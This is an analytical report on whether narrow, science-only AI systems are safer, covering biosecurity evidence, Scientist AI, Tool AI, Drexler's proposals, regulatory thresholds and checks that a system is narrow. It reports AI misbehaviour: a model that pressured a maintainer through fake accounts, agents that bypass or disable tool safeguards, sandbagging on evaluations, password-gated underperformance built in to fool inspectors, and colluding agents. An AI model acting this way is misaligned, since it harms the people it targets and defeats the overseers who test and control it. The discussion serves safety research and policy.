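A panel of cryptographers assessed the work in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about lattices with a special structure in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, if the number of steps were *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, a problem of size 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ if it were 2ⁿ. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be far beyond any existing computer.

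The panel found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards based on lattices. It expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

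Claude is a general model, but the algorithm concerns only lattices, so a system that knew only mathematics might also have found it. Keeping a system ignorant of people would therefore not prevent discoveries of this kind. This one was manageable because it did not break the main standards and because Anthropic published it, which let outside experts assess it. The mathematics behind a practical attack on current encryption would also involve no psychology, even if someone sold the attack to a criminal group.

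### Experts and novices

Specialised and general systems tend to help different people. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed that general models give many more people, including malicious ones, access to biological knowledge and problem-solving. Others focused on specialised design tools, which may let sophisticated users achieve more. Biosecurity researchers call the first effect raising the floor and the second raising the ceiling.

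A system that only returns protein sequences is little use to someone who doesn't know which protein to ask for or what to do with the answer. This gives premise 4 some support. In terms of the earlier calculation, a specialised tool may make each of 1,000 experts more dangerous, but a general model that teaches novices could raise the number of capable people to a million.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of how much general models help novices, and it found that the models helped less than many people feared. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to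 chance.

However, the trial cannot rule out a meaningful benefit. Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the true completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

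No comparable trial has measured how much specialised tools help experts. Such a trial would be hard to run because the most informative version would involve asking experts to design something dangerous.

### General agents that operate specialised tools

The division between experts and novices lasts only as long as specialised tools are hard to use. Many require users to choose the right program, prepare the data, type commands and interpret technical output. A general agent can do much of this for them. It might turn a request in ordinary language into a plan, run a protein-design program, explain the results and write to a company that makes DNA. The combined system could then plan and communicate with people, even though the protein-design program would understand people no better than before.

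The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that such combinations may have abilities that tests of either part would miss. Three studies give some idea of how far agents have come:

- At RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models as agents.
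- Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested agents on biological tasks that people do on a computer, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares the results with those of biologists who had PhDs.
- Righetti and colleagues used an agent to alter a tool instead of merely running it.

| What the agent adds | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable tool | Many models scored around 80% on simple questions, but all did worse on realistic scenarios |
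| Running the tool | Agents often managed it, but most were unreliable |
| Following technical procedures | The best models matched or beat biologists on well-documented tasks, with mixed results on creative ones |
| Altering the tool | An agent did most of the work of retraining Evo 2 |
| Dealing with suppliers and colleagues | None of these studies tested it |

The evidence for planning and technical skill is therefore much better than the evidence for social skill. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working alone, and giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. SecureBio found that agents could not yet carry out the whole process. But general models do have some social skill. In the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. *Artificial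 Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) also argues that agents make it easier to obtain materials as well as to design with them.

Pairing an AI agent with a specialised scientific tool could also lead to loss of control. An agent with unintended aims could use a protein designer just as a malicious person could, and the tool's narrowness protects people only from the tool acting alone. The Frontier Model Forum expects harmful activity to become harder to detect or interrupt as agents do more of the work themselves.

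Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 5. If people built science-only systems and no other AI, novices would find them hard to use, and each system would lack the skills to pursue a plan. But general agents already exist, and a better protein-design system makes them more capable. A company that builds such a system for safety reasons could therefore increase the danger from general systems it does not control.

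Adding a general model also supplies a safeguard that a narrow tool lacks, because a general model can often recognise a suspicious request. In Lee and colleagues' study, the closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, frequently refused tasks involving viruses, or an external filter blocked the tasks. A protein-design tool has no information about why someone wants a protein, so it cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. Refusals are far from complete protection, though. The agent that helped to retrain Evo 2 raised no objection, and the refusals in the RAND tests would have frustrated honest researchers too.

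### Access limits, data controls and screening

Developers can limit access by keeping a model on their own computers and checking who uses it. Righetti and colleagues recommend this for powerful biological models, instead of relying on filtered training data. It would also prevent users from freely retraining a model to add the knowledge that filtering left out. But it works only if nobody else releases a similar model, and a small team can sometimes build a good biological model quickly. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to make Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

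Access limits also hinder research. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* argues that scientists must study AI-designed viruses openly. New phages could treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics, and independent researchers can find errors and dangers only in work they can examine. The case for openness is strongest for tools in the lower-risk half of RAND's list, and harder to make for a model whose developers have withheld an ability that others could restore.

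Controls on data may stay effective longer than controls on software. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today, while the Protein Data Bank, which supplied its training data, cost about $12 billion. If dangerous abilities require new measurements of dangerous viruses, governments and laboratories could restrict those measurements and leave most biological data public. One proposal would divide new datasets into levels and require approval to use the most sensitive. But nobody knows how many dangerous abilities depend on new data, and restrictions come too late for data that is already public.

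Screening takes place later, when someone orders DNA. The supplier checks whether the sequence resembles a known danger and may also check the customer. These checks can stop an order whether a person, a protein-design tool or a general agent produced the design. But Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that Microsoft researchers found AI could get around some existing checks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, upgraded screening can now catch some of these altered designs, but suppliers will have to keep updating it.

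Even imperfect screening can be valuable when few people are able to attempt an attack. Suppose it stops nine attempts in ten, and every unscreened attempt succeeds. In the earlier example, if a million people have the ability, screening cuts the chance of a successful attack from about 9.5% to 1%. If 100 million people have it, the chance falls only from near certainty to 63%. Screening therefore works best alongside measures that limit the number of people with this ability.

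Protection inside the tools looks less promising. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into biological tools. It recommends combining protections in the general model, the software that runs it, the biological tools and the DNA suppliers. Nielsen would go further and make the world more resistant, as people have done with fire. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, much of it on materials, building codes and detection rather than on trying to make matches safe.

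Misuse is easier to control in some sciences than in others. Biology and chemistry involve physical materials, which suppliers can withhold and inspectors can trace. A mathematical attack on encryption is only text, so defenders have to replace the vulnerable systems before someone uses the attack. Mathematics is the science an AI could most easily master without learning about people, but governments also have the fewest ways to stop dangerous mathematical discoveries from being used.

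## How safety designs, policy proposals and laws draw the line around narrow systems

Removing an AI system's knowledge of people is one way to make it safer, but most designers of safer systems have chosen to remove something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into three properties that a system can have to different degrees: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions available to the system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). According to the paper, a system needs all three to pose the main risks of losing control, so removing any one would prevent most of those risks. Ignorance of people limits a system's intelligence in one area but leaves the other two properties unchanged.

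### Removing goals

The paper proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals and limited ability to act. Despite its name, it would also answer questions outside science. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A user could ask whether a drug will lower blood pressure or whether a government will fall by June, and in both cases the system would return only a probability.

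Scientist AI keeps a great deal of knowledge about people. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may also learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes relabelling the text before training. If a company says in a press release that a drug is safe, the training data would record only that the company said so on a certain date. The claim that the drug is safe becomes a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. To do that well, it has to learn when companies exaggerate. The aim is a system that can predict people's plans and deceptions without planning or deceiving anyone itself.

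Bengio and colleagues would never train the system on the consequences of its predictions, to keep it from acquiring goals. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. A system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to favour forecasts like this one. Training on a fixed set of past data gives it no such incentive.

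A guardrail would then use the same predictor to check each answer before release. It would withhold the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α.

The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α is a threshold. Suppose that releasing one answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, a difference in log-odds of 0.70, and releasing another raises it from one in a million to ten in a million, a difference of 2.30. With α = 1, the guardrail would release the first answer and withhold the second, although the first adds about a thousand times as much risk. Operators would therefore need a very low threshold wherever harm was already fairly likely.

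Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor could cause the harms they consider only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a catastrophe required 20 such errors, each with an independent 10% probability, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But a predictor with a hidden aim could make all 20 errors for the same reason, so the argument depends on training that gives it no such aim. The proof does not cover misuse or ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the relabelling must achieve but have not yet provided an algorithm for it.

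Misuse is a serious gap in the Scientist AI design. The 2025 paper warned that a user could ask the system to design a bioweapon or write propaganda for particular voters. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. A science-only system would be useless for writing the propaganda but might be just as useful for designing the weapon. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a wider safety architecture that would also include independent verification and operational controls.

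### Limiting autonomy and breadth

Aguirre would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He calls the rest "Tool AI". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he is least worried about systems with one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo, DeepMind's original Go program. Systems with two are more useful but riskier. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

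This line permits a clever, general system that only answers questions, however well it understands people. Aguirre lists personalised persuasion and manipulation among the significant threats from permitted AI. His remedies are mostly legal and social, such as privacy rules and AI assistants with a duty of loyalty to their users.

For systems that act with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee that states a probability of failure and gives a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. One possible reason is a mathematical proof that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but not of anything like a large AI system.

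Suleyman also wants to limit autonomy and breadth. His "humanist superintelligence" would consist of systems that "tend towards the domain specific", which he says makes them easier to align and contain. He offers little argument for this claim, and it applies better to some of his three main examples than to others. A system that designs batteries could know nothing about people, but a medical system would learn about them from patients. The third example, an AI companion for everyone who wants one, would adapt to each user's life, teach students according to their strengths and weaknesses, and push back when that was in the user's interest.

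A companion like this has no obvious domain, and it needs a detailed model of its user. A company whose companion advised millions of people every day would have unusual opportunities to influence them. Microsoft's planned healthcare model would need social skills too if patients used it directly. Suleyman admits that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a superintelligence that keeps improving, and that less safe systems might develop faster than the kind he wants.

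### Dividing the work among specialists

An older proposal, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), comes closest to the argument for science-only systems. It assumes that developers already have an AI that can improve AI systems, but that they cannot see what it knows. They would have it write the smallest program that can still learn well ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). Such a program has no room for facts it does not need, so it would not contain the first AI's vocabulary, its knowledge of history or any detailed plans for the outside world. Developers would then teach each copy a single subject from audited material, leaving out language and politics.

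Drexler argues that a system cannot guess facts that could easily have been otherwise. A theorem prover, for example, cannot work out English vocabulary from mathematics, however intelligent it is. He admits it is much harder to tell what a system might infer from informal descriptions of the world. His argument therefore supports premise 3 well for mathematics but less well for medicine.

Drexler also suggests that developers could restart a system from the same saved copy for each task, so that it wouldn't learn more about its users each time. It would forget useful experience too, but a separate catalogue could store its finished designs. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" would talk to the engineers, and another component would turn their wishes into a physical specification for the specialist systems, so the component that understood people would do none of the engineering. Drexler warns, however,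 that people could combine safe components into a dangerous system, and that there is no sharp line between the reasoning used to design a circuit and the reasoning used to plan a strategy.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, relies much less on keeping systems ignorant. He argues that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. A translation program, for example, benefits from knowing about the whole world but only translates. Knowledge of people can even make a system safer. A driving program trained only on road data may not expect a child to chase a ball, because this is common in playgrounds but rare on roads.

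A system that understands its clients could also have no incentive to manipulate them. Suppose an adviser can offer a client either a plan worth 100, which the client has a 50% chance of accepting, or a flashier plan worth 80, which has a 90% chance. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If training rewards results, the adviser does better with the flashier plan, which has an expected value of 72 against 50. If training instead rewards the value a plan would have if the client followed it, the first plan scores higher, 100 to 80, and the adviser gains nothing by persuading the client. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems that tell people what appeals to them.

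| Approach | What it removes or limits | What it leaves | Risks it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-only training | Knowledge of people | Scientific skill, and any goals that training produces | Manipulation, misleading audits |
| Scientist AI | Goals and most ways of acting | Broad knowledge, including of people | Loss of control |
| Tool AI | Autonomy, generality and intelligence in combination | Up to two of the three | Loss of control |
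| Drexler's specialists (2015) | Knowledge outside the subject, memory of past tasks | Superhuman skill in one subject | Loss of control, including through manipulation |
| Drexler's services (2019) | Open-ended tasks | Broad knowledge, including of people | Loss of control, manipulative advice |
| Humanist superintelligence | Some autonomy and breadth | Social skills, at least in companions | Loss of control |

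None of these restrictions prevents misuse by itself. Bengio and colleagues would add guardrails to prevent it, and Aguirre would limit which systems developers can release publicly.

### Where AlphaFold's safety comes from

AlphaFold has no social skills, no goals and no way to act except by returning a predicted structure. Because all three are missing, its good record cannot show which absence matters most. Systems that lack only one or two of the three can help answer that.

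A chess program has the goal of winning but no social skills. It is harmless because its goal concerns only the board and it can only choose moves. A language model trained to predict text, but not yet to follow instructions, has a lot of knowledge about people but, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is not goal-directed. It will not resist shutdown on its own, although someone could build a program around it that supplies a goal and carries out its suggestions.

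If AlphaFold's developers had also trained it on novels, but it still returned only the positions of atoms, it would be hardly any more dangerous. If they had instead given it a robotic laboratory and the goal of spreading a certain protein, it would be far more dangerous, as with the enzyme designer. This suggests that AlphaFold poses little risk of loss of control mainly because it lacks goals and ways to act.

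Ignorance of people would matter more if AlphaFold had the goal of spreading the protein but no laboratory. It could then succeed only by returning false structures that led researchers to make the protein. To choose those structures, it would have to predict how researchers would react, which requires a human model. Ignorance of people is therefore most useful as a second barrier, in a system that has acquired a goal but still depends on people to carry it out.

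Some systems will need goals and access to laboratories to be useful. The 2025 paper says narrow agents, such as one running a drug-discovery laboratory, might be safe enough if their limited abilities kept the risk small, but warns that several of them could collude. It recommends restricting their actions to their own field and using Scientist AI to check what they propose.

### Exemptions and thresholds

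Rules that treat narrow AI systems differently usually identify them by subject, training data or range of tasks, because nobody can reliably measure an AI system's goals.

In 2023, just after calling for a moratorium on training more advanced AI, Yudkowsky said that if he could dictate the law, he would exempt AI that was "just for biology" and had not learned from internet text. He wanted such systems to help make people more intelligent, which he thought had some chance of going well, unlike building an extremely intelligent AI. Without the condition about text, the exemption would cover a general language model that a company had relabelled as a biology assistant.

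*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is stricter. Its parties would ban superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. The first article allows that some kinds of AI far from superintelligence may be acceptable, but only under international supervision. Whether a system is acceptable depends on its distance from superintelligence rather than its narrowness, so even a very narrow biology system could be unacceptable if the methods behind it would help someone build a general system.

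The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties only on companies that provide general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These companies must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act does not apply to AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

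Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But such a model does not count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Models that play chess or simulate the weather also fall outside the category.

The DNA model Evo 2 would probably not count as general-purpose under this approach because it generates DNA instead of language, even though training its largest version took about 20 times the Commission's figure. That version has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, so the total is roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

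The European rule treats narrowness as a reason for lighter duties, whereas an American rule treated specialization in biology as a reason for closer attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European approach makes sense if the main worry is systems that can do almost anything, but the American one makes more sense if the worry is misuse.

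| System | Within Yudkowsky's exemption? | General-purpose under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (DNA) | Yes | Probably not |
| GraphCast (weather) | No, wrong subject | No |
| Tetra-1 (protein structures and written reasoning) | Depends on where its text came from | Depends on its training computation and what else it can do |
| o3 (the model inside MAI-DxO) | No | Yes |

The last row shows why a rule should cover the underlying model as well as the product. Under the EU's approach, OpenAI would still have the duties of a general-purpose model provider for o3, even when o3 is used in MAI-DxO, which only diagnoses patients.

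### Checking that a system is narrow

An exemption also needs inspectors who can tell whether a system qualifies. Filtering knowledge out of training data withstands later retraining better than machine unlearning, which suppresses something a model has already learned and can also suppress beneficial uses of the same knowledge. Inspectors should therefore check a system more closely if its knowledge of people was supposedly removed by unlearning than if that knowledge was filtered out of its training data.

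**Training data.** The most direct check is to read the system's training data. This might be manageable for a system trained on one audited subject, as in Drexler's 2015 proposal. For a large dataset, inspectors would have to rely on samples and automatic searches. Suppose a dataset has 10 billion documents, of which one in 10,000 is a conversation. An inspector who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of the million conversations. Reading 50,000 would cut that chance to under 1%, but most teams could not do this by hand. Even a perfect search would miss what a system might infer from data that never mention people.

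A developer could also show the inspector the wrong dataset, or start from a general model and disclose only the later training. Records of computing power could expose some of this. Keep The Future Human proposes standardised tracking and verification of the computing power that AI developers use. Suitably designed chips could confirm what a company ran without revealing its trade secrets. If a developer declares a training run of 10²² operations but the chips recorded 10²⁴, it has left some computation undeclared. But a small amount of training on data about people would not stand out in such records.

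**Ability tests.** An inspector could instead test whether the system can predict or change what people believe. A high score would be good evidence that the system is not narrow, but a low score is harder to interpret because the inspector may have asked in the wrong way. GPT-5, for example, failed quizzes about beliefs that it could manipulate in practice. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may deliberately do badly. This is mainly a concern with systems that are not narrow, since a system that knew nothing about people would have little idea what an inspector wanted to find. However, a dishonest developer could make even a less capable system score misleadingly low by training it to answer social questions badly unless the prompt contained a password.

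**Retraining tests.** Retraining usually brings back hidden knowledge quickly, so an inspector could train a copy of the system on conversations and measure how fast it improves. Almost any large network will learn about people eventually, so the inspector should compare the result with that of an untrained network of the same size. Suppose the untrained network needs 10 billion words to reach a certain score and the inspected system needs only 100 million. The system may have had hidden knowledge of people. But it may instead have learned general reasoning from science that makes every new subject easier, in which case it lacked that knowledge at inspection but could gain it quickly. The inspector would have good reason to refuse the exemption in both cases, at least if the developer planned to release the parameters.

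Slow improvement is less conclusive, because someone else may know a better way to retrain the system. The test also requires full access to the parameters, and it may create the system that the rule is supposed to prevent, so inspectors would have to run it on secure computers and delete the result. So far, few developers of open-weight models test what their models could do after someone has retrained them for harm.

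All three checks examine a system on its own, but its owner could connect it to a general agent after it passes. An exemption would therefore have to specify what the owner may connect to the system and require a new inspection of the combination whenever those connections change.
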